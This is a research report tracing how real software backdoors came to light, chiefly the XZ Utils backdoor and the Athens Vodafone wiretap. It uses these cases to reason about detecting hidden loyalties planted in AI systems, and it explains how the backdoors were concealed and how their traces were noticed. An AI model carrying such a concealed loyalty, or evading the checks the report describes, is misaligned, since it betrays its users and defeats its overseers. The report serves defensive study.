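# How planted backdoors have been discovered, and what that implies for finding hidden loyalties in AI systems

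## Planted backdoors and the steps by which they come to light

A planted backdoor is a secret way into a system, or a secret function within it, that someone put there on purpose. The system can be a program, a firewall or a telephone exchange. An outside intruder may plant the backdoor, or an insider may, someone who has legitimate access through a job or through trust earned in a project. The people who run and rely on the system do not know about the backdoor, so the public record includes only backdoors that somebody found.

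Four discoveries are documented well enough to trace from the first clue to the proof. The programmer Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how logins that used a lot of processor time, along with some odd errors, led him to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux. In Athens in 2005, an inquiry into undelivered text messages uncovered rogue software that was tapping about 100 phones, including the Greek prime minister's, as Prevelakis and Spinellis recount in *The Athens Affair*. In November 2020, an alert about a newly registered phone led the security company FireEye to an implant in the updates of Orion, a network management product of the Texas firm SolarWinds, according to FireEye's chief executive, Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. Worrall (2015) announced in *Important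 Juniper Security Announcement* that an internal code review at Juniper, a maker of network equipment, had found unauthorized code in the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls.

AI systems now raise a similar problem, because someone could give one a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group against the system's declared purpose. Would such a loyalty leave noticeable signs, and would people find it by looking or only by chance?

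### Backdoors and bugs

InterBase, a database whose users included Boeing, Nokia and the Boston Stock Exchange, contained a secret account with a fixed password in every version from 1994 on. Anyone who knew the password could change any data in the database, and its owners could not delete the account. CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001), a warning from the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the account to maintainers inside Borland, the company that sold InterBase. Their motive seems to have been harmless. In *Security hole found in Borland database* (Shankland, 2001), the founder of InterBase, who had left before the account was added, said it let one part of the software communicate with another part that required a password.

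Heartbleed, an ordinary bug, did a similar kind of damage. It was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many internet services use. In Deutsche Telekom's *Heartbleed developer talks about the error in OpenSSL programm*, the programmer responsible said that he failed to check that a length value was realistic while adding a feature, and that the colleague who reviewed the code missed the error too. A stranger could send a false length and make a server return pieces of its memory, including security-related data.

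Intent separates the two cases, and official definitions disagree on whether it matters. The *backdoor* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires only an "undocumented way of gaining access" to a system. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy commission, wrote of an "intentionally designed vulnerability", wording that appears in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a test in which intent, consent and access are all necessary conditions.

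Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, offer the most exact version. They describe a system as a set of states and the conditions for passing from one state to another, and then compare several versions of that description: what the builder designed, what the running system can do, and what the user expects of it. A backdoor exists in the first two and is missing from the third. It also needs a trigger, the input or circumstance that activates it. Their categories come out like this:

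| | In the builder's design | In the running system | In the user's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal privileged access, such as an administrator's login | yes | yes | yes |
| Intentional backdoor | yes | yes | no |
| Deniable backdoor | impossible to tell | yes | no |
| Accidental vulnerability | no | yes | no |

A planted backdoor does not require malice, and the table does not include it. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) has a class for flaws that are intentional but non-malicious, such as a remote maintenance feature that also lets strangers in. The InterBase account fits this class. A forgotten debugging login is a borderline case, because a programmer wrote it deliberately and then neglected to remove it. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors automatically, lists such a login as an unintentional backdoor.

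### Source code, updates, signatures and logs

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out, and few people can read those. An investigator who has only the compiled program must work backwards to its logic, which Mandia told Congress takes "very special skills". Open-source projects publish their source code for anyone to inspect, while most commercial suppliers keep theirs private. Publishing the source code helps less if it differs from what people install. In the XZ case, Freund found that one part of the backdoor was in the project's packaged releases but not in its public source repository.

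Suppliers change their products through updates, which customers routinely install. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that SolarWinds customers logged in to a website, typed a password and waited for the new version to arrive on their servers. To protect an update during delivery, a supplier attaches a digital signature, a code that it computes from the file with a secret key. The customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file since the supplier signed it. The check cannot reveal earlier tampering. SolarWinds itself signed the package containing the hostile component, and BTW Media's *SolarWinds Orion and the build system compromise* points out that a signature does not prove that the product matches the code reviewers approved. A signature also does not help if the culprit holds the key, and Liguori (2024),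 in *Re*, a reply to Freund's message, thought this was clearly the case with XZ.

One supplier's product can therefore carry a backdoor to thousands of organisations without any of them being careless. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from the US government's audit office, gives the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update. The intruders then exploited a much smaller group; Mandia spoke of dozens of breached organisations. For firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras, *ROSA* puts the possible reach in the millions. Wide distribution also helps defenders, because any customer might discover the backdoor. Once FireEye had found the implant in its own copy of Orion, the other customers could look for it in theirs.

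A log is a system's running record of events such as logins, errors and changes. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), a comment on the Athens case, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin urged everyone who designs or operates systems, not only security staff, to take logging seriously, because the logs that matter may have been kept for a purpose other than security. Logs are also easy to lose. Four months after the Athens discovery, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped out their access logs. Prevelakis and Spinellis cite the company's handling of key log files as a big reason they could not say who was responsible.

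### Accident, anomaly, audit and tip-off

A single backdoor can be found by accident, through an anomaly and in an audit, because these terms describe different aspects of a discovery. People who retell these cases tend to treat the three as mutually exclusive.

"Accident" and "audit" describe what the finder was doing, while "anomaly" describes the clue. A discovery is accidental if the finder was not looking for a security problem. An audit is a deliberate examination of a system, its code or its records to find faults or tampering. A trace is any observable effect of a backdoor or its use, such as a delay, an error, a log entry or a changed file. An anomaly is a trace that differs from what someone expected or that sets off an automatic alarm.

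The XZ discovery was an accident that began with an anomaly. Freund, posting as AndresFreundTec, wrote that he "accidentally found a security issue while benchmarking postgres changes". He was measuring the speed of a database and noticed processor use that he could not account for. FireEye's discovery also began with an anomaly, but it was not an accident, because the anomaly set off a security alarm and the people who responded were looking for intruders. By the end they were auditing the whole SolarWinds platform, taking it apart to find the source. Juniper's code review was an audit from the start, though an anomaly may have prompted it.

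A backdoor can also be discovered through a tip-off from someone who knows of it or suspects it, in which case the recipient doesn't have to notice anything first. FireEye learned of the SolarWinds backdoor through a long investigation, but by Mandia's account, the campaign's other victims did not know that anyone had breached them until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

### The four steps of a discovery

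Discovering a planted backdoor, however it happens, takes four steps: the backdoor leaves a trace, someone notices it, someone follows it to its cause, and someone recognises the cause as deliberate. Any of these steps can fail even when the others would have succeeded.

A backdoor that nobody has used yet may show no effect beyond its presence in the code, and past use may leave no trace if nobody kept a log. The InterBase backdoor was at least visible in the program, which contained the account name and password in plain text.

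The backdoor account in InterBase went unrecognised for about six years after its release. For the last five months of that time, anyone could read the password, because Borland had published the source code in July 2000. A programmer on Firebird, an open-source offshoot of InterBase, spotted the account on 18 December. Shankland noted that nothing had prevented a malicious programmer from finding it first. Heartbleed, a mistake introduced into OpenSSL in 2011, also went unnoticed for years. Two teams found it independently in the spring of 2014, within about two weeks of each other. The security writer Bruce Schneier observed in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL and none took the time to review the code after its release.

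Following a trace takes effort, and most odd events have ordinary explanations. At FireEye, an alert showed that someone had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. This happens a lot when a popular new model comes out, as Mandia said, so a busy analyst might have closed the case. Someone checked instead, and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone. Freund, by contrast, missed a warning some weeks before he found the XZ backdoor. He saw a strange error message in his automated tests, but understood it only in hindsight.

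The last step is the most disputed. In 1994, Landwehr and colleagues granted that someone could disguise a malicious flaw as a mistake, but they expected to tell the two apart in practice, since nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as a useful service while abusing its user's rights) by accident. Thomas and Francillon argue that if the way in looks like a bug, a deniable backdoor can't be distinguished from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. Both positions seem right about different kinds of code, because a programmer can forget a length check but can't add a secret password by accident.

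For the second sort, an investigator needs evidence from outside the code. The project's change history may show who inserted the lines and when, as it did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. The investigator can also ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon admit that such arguments rest on human intuition and are not proof. Intuition can also mistake an innocent bug for a backdoor. After Heartbleed became public, rumours spread that it was a backdoor for government spies, and the programmer who had introduced the bug gave an interview partly to deny them (Los Angeles Times, 2014).

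Backdoors that pass for programming mistakes are hard to count. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real-world backdoors and found none of them deniable. Perhaps people who plant backdoors rarely disguise them, or perhaps the disguised ones are on other lists because programmers fixed them as ordinary bugs. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, has the same limit. In its random sample of 521 security advisories, 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, but a backdoor mistaken for a programming error would fall in the other 83%.

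### Luck

For comparing discoveries, it is useful to distinguish luck from accident. A discovery is lucky to the extent that it depended on circumstances that neither the defenders nor their procedures had arranged, and accidental if the finder was looking for something else. The Athens discovery was accidental, because Vodafone was investigating a messaging fault. But the telephone exchange reported errors because its makers had built it to, and Vodafone called in the manufacturer because operators do that with faults they cannot explain. Luck mattered mainly at the first step, when the rogue software caused errors that nobody on the defending side had arranged.

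The discovery of the XZ backdoor depended on luck at more points. Freund, writing as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, said he had not noticed a delay while logging in, as a reader of the Linux news site LWN had suggested. He had wanted a quiet machine for his measurements and saw login processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the attempts were failing on wrong usernames. He then happened to remember the earlier error. It "really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote. Audits also depend on luck, because a reviewer who has time for only a tenth of the code may miss the file that contains the backdoor.

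## XZ Utils: unexplained processor use noticed during a benchmark

In March 2024, Andres Freund, who works on the open-source database PostgreSQL, was testing whether a colleague's change made it slower. He told Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast on computer engineering, that the slowdown he was measuring was only 1 or 2%. A computer's other activity can easily hide an effect that small, and his results varied more than he liked. He looked at the list of running programs to see whether the machine was really idle, and saw that a process called sshd appeared every so often and used a fair amount of processor time.

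Sshd accepts logins over SSH, the usual way to control a Linux server remotely. Freund's machine was reachable from the internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in to any address they find. Their attempts were failing because the usernames were wrong, and rejecting them should have used almost no processor time. Freund had been benchmarking for several hours and had seen the sshd processes more than once before he decided to find out what they were doing.

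### From the processor use to the backdoor

Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records where in a program the processor spends its time. It showed time being spent in liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils, even though logging in shouldn't require any compression. The profiler also could not identify the functions responsible, which it normally can. Freund considered innocent explanations, such as a fault in the profiler, and he dropped the investigation and resumed it a couple of times.

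After about half an hour, the problem began to look familiar. About a month earlier, his automated PostgreSQL tests had started to fail because Valgrind, which checks programs for memory errors, was reporting a fault. He had looked into it, run out of time before a trip, and silenced the warning, hoping a new version would fix it. His computer still had a history of the commands he typed then, and liblzma turned up in both investigations.

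Freund measured the half-second login delay only after he had noticed the problem, although in the popular version of the story the delay is what he noticed first. Posting as andresfreund, he denied that version on the day of the disclosure, and he again called it a myth in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). In the message that made the backdoor public, he reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The delay then became a useful test. The problem came and went as he tried different ways of starting the login server, and he could tell at once by timing a login whether the backdoor was active.

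He could not name a single moment when he knew there was a backdoor. The extra processor use occurred before sshd had properly started, which is rare in a program of that size. When he built the library himself, the build produced the same file more than once, with different contents. For a while he blamed Debian, his Linux distribution (Linux packaged with other software), because a copy built from XZ's public repository was clean. Then he found the same malicious code in the XZ project's own release.

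On 28 March, Freund alerted Debian and a private list of Linux distributors. He would normally have told the project's security contact, but that was Jia Tan, the maintainer who had added the suspicious files. He made the discovery public on 29 March, a few days after becoming sure that something was wrong. Freund said he was not a security researcher or a reverse engineer, and he had not established exactly how an intruder would get in. Over the following days, other people worked out that only someone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor.

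### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021 with a harmless contribution from Jia Tan, a name that may stand for one person or a group. Lasse Collin, who had maintained XZ for years as an unpaid hobby, accepted several more. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project to a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. On 29 June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

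Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, and *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (Corbet, 2024) reports a widespread belief that someone created the accounts to bully Collin and then abandoned them. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and Tan first published a release in March 2023. Almost a year later, on 23 February 2024, Tan added the hostile code. Tan published it in version 5.6.0 the next day and released a revised backdoor in version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

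Freund considered whether someone had taken over an honest maintainer's computer, but thought it less likely because the activity had gone on for weeks and Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. If he is right, Tan was an insider who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust.

According to Freund, nearly all of the half-second delay came from the backdoor's own disguise, which made simple look-ups take far more work than they needed. He guessed that less experienced people had overused techniques built by more skilled colleagues, and he also thought that the attackers, despite their earlier patience, were in a hurry. Developers of systemd, the software that starts services on many Linux systems, had been discussing since late January how to make it depend on fewer libraries, and on 29 February one of them proposed a change that would apparently have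 cut the connection between liblzma and sshd. The evidence for a rush is circumstantial, but Freund also noticed that Tan had added new test files less than a day before the release, without any test that used them.

### How far it had spread

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its development branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. The backdoor also reached Fedora's development version, the beta of Fedora 40 and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, concluded that the attack had affected "a very limited set of worldwide systems" and found no sign of further tampering on them.

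Tan was trying to get more distributions to include the backdoor. Starting on 27 February, Tan emailed Richard Jones, a Red Hat developer, to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 28 March, the day of Freund's private warning, Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1. The backdoor went undetected for 33 days, counting from the release of 5.6.0 to that warning. Most of the distributions that had included it by then had it only in pre-release versions.

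### The missed warning

Fedora's developers had come close to finding the backdoor more than three weeks earlier. On 4 March, *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (Scott, 2024) reported to Red Hat that about 130 of roughly 1,000 automated tests in a project called PCP had begun to fail over a weekend. Valgrind was detecting invalid writes to memory. Scott had noticed that a new version of liblzma had just arrived and suggested starting the investigation there.

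Jones investigated the report and found that even a program that did nothing produced the error if it loaded liblzma. His copy of the error message included the name of the function through which the backdoor started. Jones (2024) wrote on Fedora's mailing list that his team had put the new version into Fedora 40 at the XZ author's request, believing the change was safe, and that they were "still not quite sure what is going on". He stopped the errors by turning off an optional feature of the library, but left the report open because he considered this a workaround.

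On 8 March Tan published a change that supposedly fixed the Valgrind errors, which the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes as an effective misdirection. Tan actually fixed them the next day by replacing the files that contained the backdoor. Jones wrote that version 5.6.1 had fixed the problem, and Fedora, which had in effect tested the backdoor for Tan, closed the report about two hours later.

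It is hard to blame the Fedora developers much, because they noticed the trace, followed it to the right library and stopped when the project's own maintainer gave an explanation for it. After the disclosure, Mark Wielaard commented in the same bug report that Tan's explanation sounded somewhat plausible. He doubted that he would have been suspicious, though in hindsight he saw no real reason for the fault to show up only under Valgrind. On Valgrind's mailing list, Mark W. (2024) urged people to take such errors seriously and always investigate them. That is good advice, but following it takes a lot of time, since most memory errors are just bugs.

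Version 5.6.0 also triggered an ordinary bug that at least one person later mistook for the backdoor. On the day of the release, Penßel (2024) reported that its tests were crashing on Gentoo, another distribution, and Tan helped to diagnose the fault. When a reader suggested on 30 March that the backdoor had caused the crashes, the Gentoo developer Sam James replied firmly that it had not. The crashes came from a separate compiler problem, and the relevant part of the backdoor had never run on Gentoo. People who search old records for missed warnings can therefore mistake unrelated bugs for signs of a backdoor.

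### Coincidence, skill and open code

In the two podcasts, Freund supported his remark about coincidences by naming most of the circumstances below and saying what he thought might have happened without them.

| Circumstance | Without it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| He was measuring performance before this PostgreSQL release | He might have been reviewing and polishing code, as before other releases | Chance |
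| Scanners were trying to log in | Sshd would have had little to do | Chance |
| The machine was idle, with its processor's temporary speed boost off | The bursts would have been shorter and harder to see | His benchmarking method |
| He had disabled password logins | He could have put the processor use down to ordinary encryption | His security settings |
| Valgrind had already given a warning | He might not have kept going | Automated tests |
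| Debian had not yet moved to version 5.6.1 | He was not sure he would have worked it out | Chance |
| The backdoor was slow | He would probably have noticed nothing | The attackers |

Several of these were habits of careful engineering, although none was meant for finding backdoors. Even the Valgrind warning depended on Freund's habit of compiling his programs with a setting that makes them easier to profile. As he understood it, the first version of the backdoor mishandled programs built that way. Fedora had just made the same setting its default, so its developers saw the errors too.

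Freund's skill clearly helped him find the backdoor, but it was not enough by itself. He had worked on database performance for years, and when his debugger was unreliable, he used a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes. He was just as skilled in February, when he looked at the Valgrind error and gave up. "With the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time," he told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. In March he had a second symptom to investigate, and he had no meetings on the first day of his investigation.

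Open code helped Freund investigate once he was suspicious. Although he had no connection with XZ, he could build the library himself, read its history and see who had added the backdoor's files. With a closed product, he would have had to ask the supplier, in this case Tan. Openness did less to raise suspicion in the first place. The files were in a public repository for a month, and Freund thought the attackers could have put the rest of the backdoor there too without anyone noticing. An automatic comparison of the release with the repository might have caught the part that was only in the release.

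Corbet described two camps, one crediting the free-software community's diligence and the other "incredible luck", and concluded that both could be right. Each seems right about a different part of the discovery. Noticing the problem was mostly luck, but skill and open code let one outsider get from unexplained processor use to a public warning within days.

Freund was unsure how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted. He didn't think it would have been years, but a faster version might have survived until someone investigated a break-in. He also attributed some of the luck to the systemd developers, who were trimming their software as a precaution. Without that work, the attackers might have taken the time to do a better job.

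### Packages that gave themselves away

Attackers' mistakes have exposed other planted code. The JavaScript package event-stream had about 1.9 million downloads a week, but its owner no longer used it. In September 2018 he accepted a stranger's offer to take it over (Schneider, 2018, *event-stream vulnerability explained*). The new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which contained hidden code for stealing bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet.

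The code used a deprecated encryption function, one that programmers were supposed to stop using, and this set off a warning in nodemon, a programming tool that relied on event-stream. In *Deprecation warning at start*, nodemon's users discussed the warning as an ordinary fault, and one of them posted a trace that named flatmap-stream. The theft could work only inside Copay, but people with no connection to Copay saw the warning.

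They had been seeing it since late October, but no one worked out the cause until 21 November. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018) dates the official advisory from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, to 26 November. By then people had downloaded the malicious package nearly 8 million times, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* (2018). Schneider called the attack "virtually undetectable" apart from that mistake, although he noted that flatmap-stream had a single contributor and no earlier downloads, which anyone who looked might have found suspicious.

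A failed build also helped expose malicious code in September 2025, after attackers used a developer's npm account to add the code to at least 18 popular packages. The code relied on a function missing from older versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Jscrambler's *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again* lists the resulting build error among the first public signals. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Aikido, a Belgian firm that automatically scans new package versions, also found the code, so defenders did not have to rely on the error.

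The best-documented recent case is LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models from different providers. At 10:52 UTC on 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded a version that stole passwords and keys and tried to install a lasting backdoor. Six minutes later, a code editor on an engineer's laptop at the company FutureSearch downloaded it automatically. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly. The laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running, and the engineer forced it to shut down.

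FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation that the engineer then carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. Claude Code's first analysis wrongly found "no malicious indicators" and attributed the flood of processes to a runaway loop, probably in Claude Code itself. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 a search of the installed packages found the malicious file. After checking a fresh download in isolation, the engineer emailed PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and published a warning at 12:02, 70 minutes after the upload.

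PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package before PyPI quarantined it, two and a half hours after the upload. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the package, the first of them 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. In a related attack on another package, telnyx, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and PyPI's system quarantined that package automatically because it already trusted the people reporting it. These quick reports give some reason to doubt the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument, reported by InfoQ (2026), that the LiteLLM malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the attackers' mistake, though he may be right.

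## The Athens wiretap: a faulty update and undelivered text messages

The intruders who tapped phones on Vodafone's Greek network also gave themselves away by a mistake, but only after their software had been running for almost six months. It ran inside telephone exchanges, the large computers that connect calls. Modern exchanges have a lawful-interception function, which copies a number's calls onto a second line so that police with a warrant can listen. Vodafone's exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, contained this function, but Vodafone had never paid to activate it.

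The rogue software secretly activated the wiretapping function built into the phone network's switches and sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators called shadow phones. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and journalists. The intruders probably recorded the calls, though nobody has found any recordings.

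### From the first error to Ericsson's warning

Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the sequence of events from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. The first shadow phones were active by early June 2004. Between 4 and 10 August the intruders installed their software in three exchanges, and by 11 August, two days before the Athens Olympics opened, they had entered the numbers to tap. In late October they added a fourth exchange but did not use it for monitoring.

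On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software on that fourth exchange and set up two test numbers there. The update led to the wiretap's discovery because it interfered with text messages arriving from another operator, and the exchange automatically produced a failure report. Accounts of the disruption vary. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) mentions hundreds of undelivered messages, while Neos Kosmos, in an English version of an investigation by the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, reports that thousands of subscribers had complained by the next morning.

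The exchange stopped logging the errors the next day, and they seemed unusual but fairly harmless at the time. Vodafone still asked Ericsson to find the cause, and Ericsson's technicians spent several weeks on it with help from headquarters in Sweden.

The technicians began with the exchange's dumps, which are copies of all its programs and data, saved at regular intervals. Engineers use them to diagnose faults or restore the system. In the dumps the technicians found two areas of memory that held the tapped phone numbers, and then the rogue programs. They reconstructed an approximation of the source code, about 6,500 lines long, from the compiled code, and ran the programs in a simulated exchange to see how they behaved. Older dumps showed when the taps had been active and who had called whom.

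Studying stored copies had a big advantage because the rogue software, which changed what a running exchange displayed to its operators, could not change what someone saw when examining a dump on a separate computer.

On 4 March Ericsson warned Vodafone that someone had installed unauthorised software. The backdoor had gone undetected for exactly seven months from the first day of installation. Ericsson probably found it easy to recognise the backdoor as deliberate, because it had made the exchanges and could tell its own changes from someone else's. According to an Ericsson incident report quoted by The Intercept, neither company had known about the changes or knew who had supplied or loaded them.

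### An audit with nothing to compare

Ericsson also sold a system for managing interception. An operator enters each warrant into it, and it sends the exchange a command to start the tap. This produces a list of authorised taps and a list of active taps, which an auditor can compare. An active tap that is not on the authorised list is a good sign of an intruder.

The exchanges had received the copying function in a software upgrade in early 2003, although Vodafone had not bought the management system. The Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005. An auditor would therefore have had no list of authorised taps and no particular reason to expect any.

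The two companies disagreed about whether Vodafone knew it had the function. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* quotes a June 2006 Wall Street Journal article in which Vodafone claimed that Ericsson had never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece about it. Ericsson's head in Greece testified that the sales staff and the manuals had covered it. A letter that came with the 2003 upgrade mentioned the function, which supports Ericsson's account, though the right people at Vodafone may never have read the letter.

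The management system might not have exposed the taps. The rogue software stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and kept them out of the exchange's official list, so comparing that list with the management system's might have shown no discrepancy.

Another check should have exposed the rogue software without any list of warrants. Before technicians install an upgrade or a patch, they normally verify the existing software using checksums, codes computed from the software that change if anyone alters it. In this case, the technicians noticed nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis say they don't know why, but they "suspect" that the rogue software also falsified the checksums. The technicians may instead have skipped the check.

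On 11 February 2005, while Ericsson was still investigating, a routine upgrade removed the rogue software from one exchange, apparently without anyone noticing. If Vodafone had upgraded all four exchanges a month earlier, the taps might have ended without anyone at either company learning of them.

### Information the companies already had

Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Ericsson and Vodafone "had at their fingertips all the information they needed" to discover the intrusion long before the text messages failed. The tapped numbers were in the stored dumps. Analyzing the call records might also have revealed that calls to the shadow phones coincided with calls on the monitored phones, and phone companies already ran similar analyses to study their customers.

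ADAE, the Greek regulator for the privacy of communications, also thought that Vodafone had neglected warnings. Its annual report for 2006, *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων Έτους 2006*, lists a fine of €1.5 million for failing to protect privacy in connection with alarms in the exchanges, but the entry doesn't date the alarms, which could be the ones from January 2005.

One Vodafone employee may have noticed a sign of the wiretap earlier. Costas Tsalikidis, who managed network planning, wrote in a notebook that certain antennas were overloaded and that people were trying to find out why. His brother told The Intercept that the notebook dated from October and November 2004 and that the same antennas turned out to be connected with the wiretap. If he is right, the overloading was a missed warning, much like the memory error that Freund set aside before his trip. But Neos Kosmos dates a note about overloading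 to a few weeks before Tsalikidis died in March 2005, when Ericsson was probably already investigating. Antennas also get overloaded for many ordinary reasons.

The main problem with the claim is that, although the companies had the data, nobody had a reason to examine it until the intruders' own update went wrong. The intruders had changed 29 of the exchange software's about 1,760 modules, and engineers mostly open a dump when something has broken. Even with a known fault and date, finding the cause took more than five weeks. As Prevelakis and Spinellis acknowledge, different parts of the company owned the call records and the billing data. Someone would have had to combine the two to look for wiretaps on a network that officially had no means of wiretapping.

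### What disappeared after the discovery

Vodafone's technicians isolated the rogue software on 7 March. The next day the company's chief executive in Greece, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He briefed ministers and the prime minister's office on 10 March, according to the chronology in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017).

Koronias said he had acted to protect his customers' privacy. His defence has some merit, since leaving the software in place would have let strangers go on listening to the prime minister. But the removal deprived the police of their best chance of an arrest. With the software still running, they could have quietly monitored the shadow phones and located them. The head of Greek intelligence told the parliamentary committee that "the string broke" at the moment of the shutdown. An AI company that found a hidden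 loyalty in a model already in use would face a similar conflict between stopping it and studying it.

Prevelakis and Spinellis consider it almost certain that the shutdown alerted the intruders. But in their timeline, the shadow phones made no more calls from 4 March, the day of Ericsson's warning and three days before anyone isolated the software. Someone inside one of the companies may have tipped off the intruders. The timeline is weak evidence of a leak, though, because it may refer only to outgoing calls, which these phones seldom made.

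Other evidence disappeared through ordinary housekeeping:

| Evidence | What it might have shown | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The exchanges' transaction logs | How and when someone installed the software | The exchanges kept them for only five days, because billing data had priority for the storage space |
| Logs of the servers used to reach the exchanges | Who had logged in | An upgrade of two of the three servers wiped them in July 2005, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy |
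| Visitor books | Who had entered the building when the update went wrong | Vodafone destroyed them when their six-month retention period ended |

The visitor books may have been the worst loss, because according to a state report cited by Prevelakis and Spinellis, the last person to access the exchange before the messages failed had a visitor's badge. The transaction logs from January were gone before Ericsson understood what it had found. But the server logs and the visitor books survived for about four months after the discovery, so an instruction to keep everything would have saved them.

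The authorities were slow too. The police could have impounded the equipment, but they apparently feared disrupting the phone network, so they mostly interviewed employees and collected what Vodafone gave them. ADAE set up its technical committee on 2 February 2006, the day the government made the affair public and almost eleven months after Ericsson's warning.

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. This included €53 million for the 106 tapped numbers, at €500,000 each, €15 million for obstructing ADAE's work, and €1.5 million each for shutting down the software and for not informing the regulator. Vodafone called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and planned to appeal (Pinsent Masons, *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal*). The telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million in October 2007 (Belic, 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*).

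Prevelakis and Spinellis worry that punishing operators encourages them to hide such incidents. They have a point, at least about the largest penalty, because a company that never investigated the undelivered messages and let a routine upgrade wipe the software might have paid nothing.

### Findings and accusations about responsibility

The investigators learned far more about the software than about the people behind it. In 2006, ADAE concluded that help from Vodafone insiders had been "absolutely necessary" in certain phases, according to Neos Kosmos. A year later, Prevelakis and Spinellis thought an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of one and considered a remote break-in possible. The necessary skills were rare but available in Athens, where a local company, Intracom Telecom, had written much of Ericsson's exchange software for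 15 years.

Some people also suspected Tsalikidis, who had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software on Vodafone's behalf, of helping the intruders. His mother found him hanged on 9 March 2005, the day after the removal order. His family believes that someone killed him because of what he had discovered. Greek prosecutors closed the case in 2006, having found no sign of a crime against him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had failed to investigate the death properly, according to its *Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee* (2017). The court also noted that nobody had established his involvement in the wiretap. A Greek prosecutor then filed murder charges against unknown perpetrators, according to iNFOnews' *Greek phone executive’s death in wiretap case ruled murder*. The charges did not settle how he died, despite that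 headline.

The most specific evidence concerns the shadow phones. According to Neos Kosmos, ADAE found in 2011 that four phones from a shop in Piraeus had served as shadow phones, and that someone had later used at least one of them with a SIM card registered to the US embassy. In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy employee on espionage charges. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) counts three of the four phones as shadow phones and adds that Greek media described the man as a member of a CIA team. The shop's manager testified that the man's wife had bought the phones. A cousin of the man told reporters that he could not have done it. Statewatch's *GREECE* reports that a prosecutor later proposed putting him on trial. Neither the warrant nor the proposal is a court's finding of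 guilt.

In 2015, an unnamed former US intelligence official told The Intercept and Kathimerini that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to guard the Olympics against terrorists. The official said the agency was supposed to remove them after the Games but secretly turned them back on. An NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden mentions operations against "Greek communications providers" during the preparations for the Games, though the quoted passage does not name Vodafone. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

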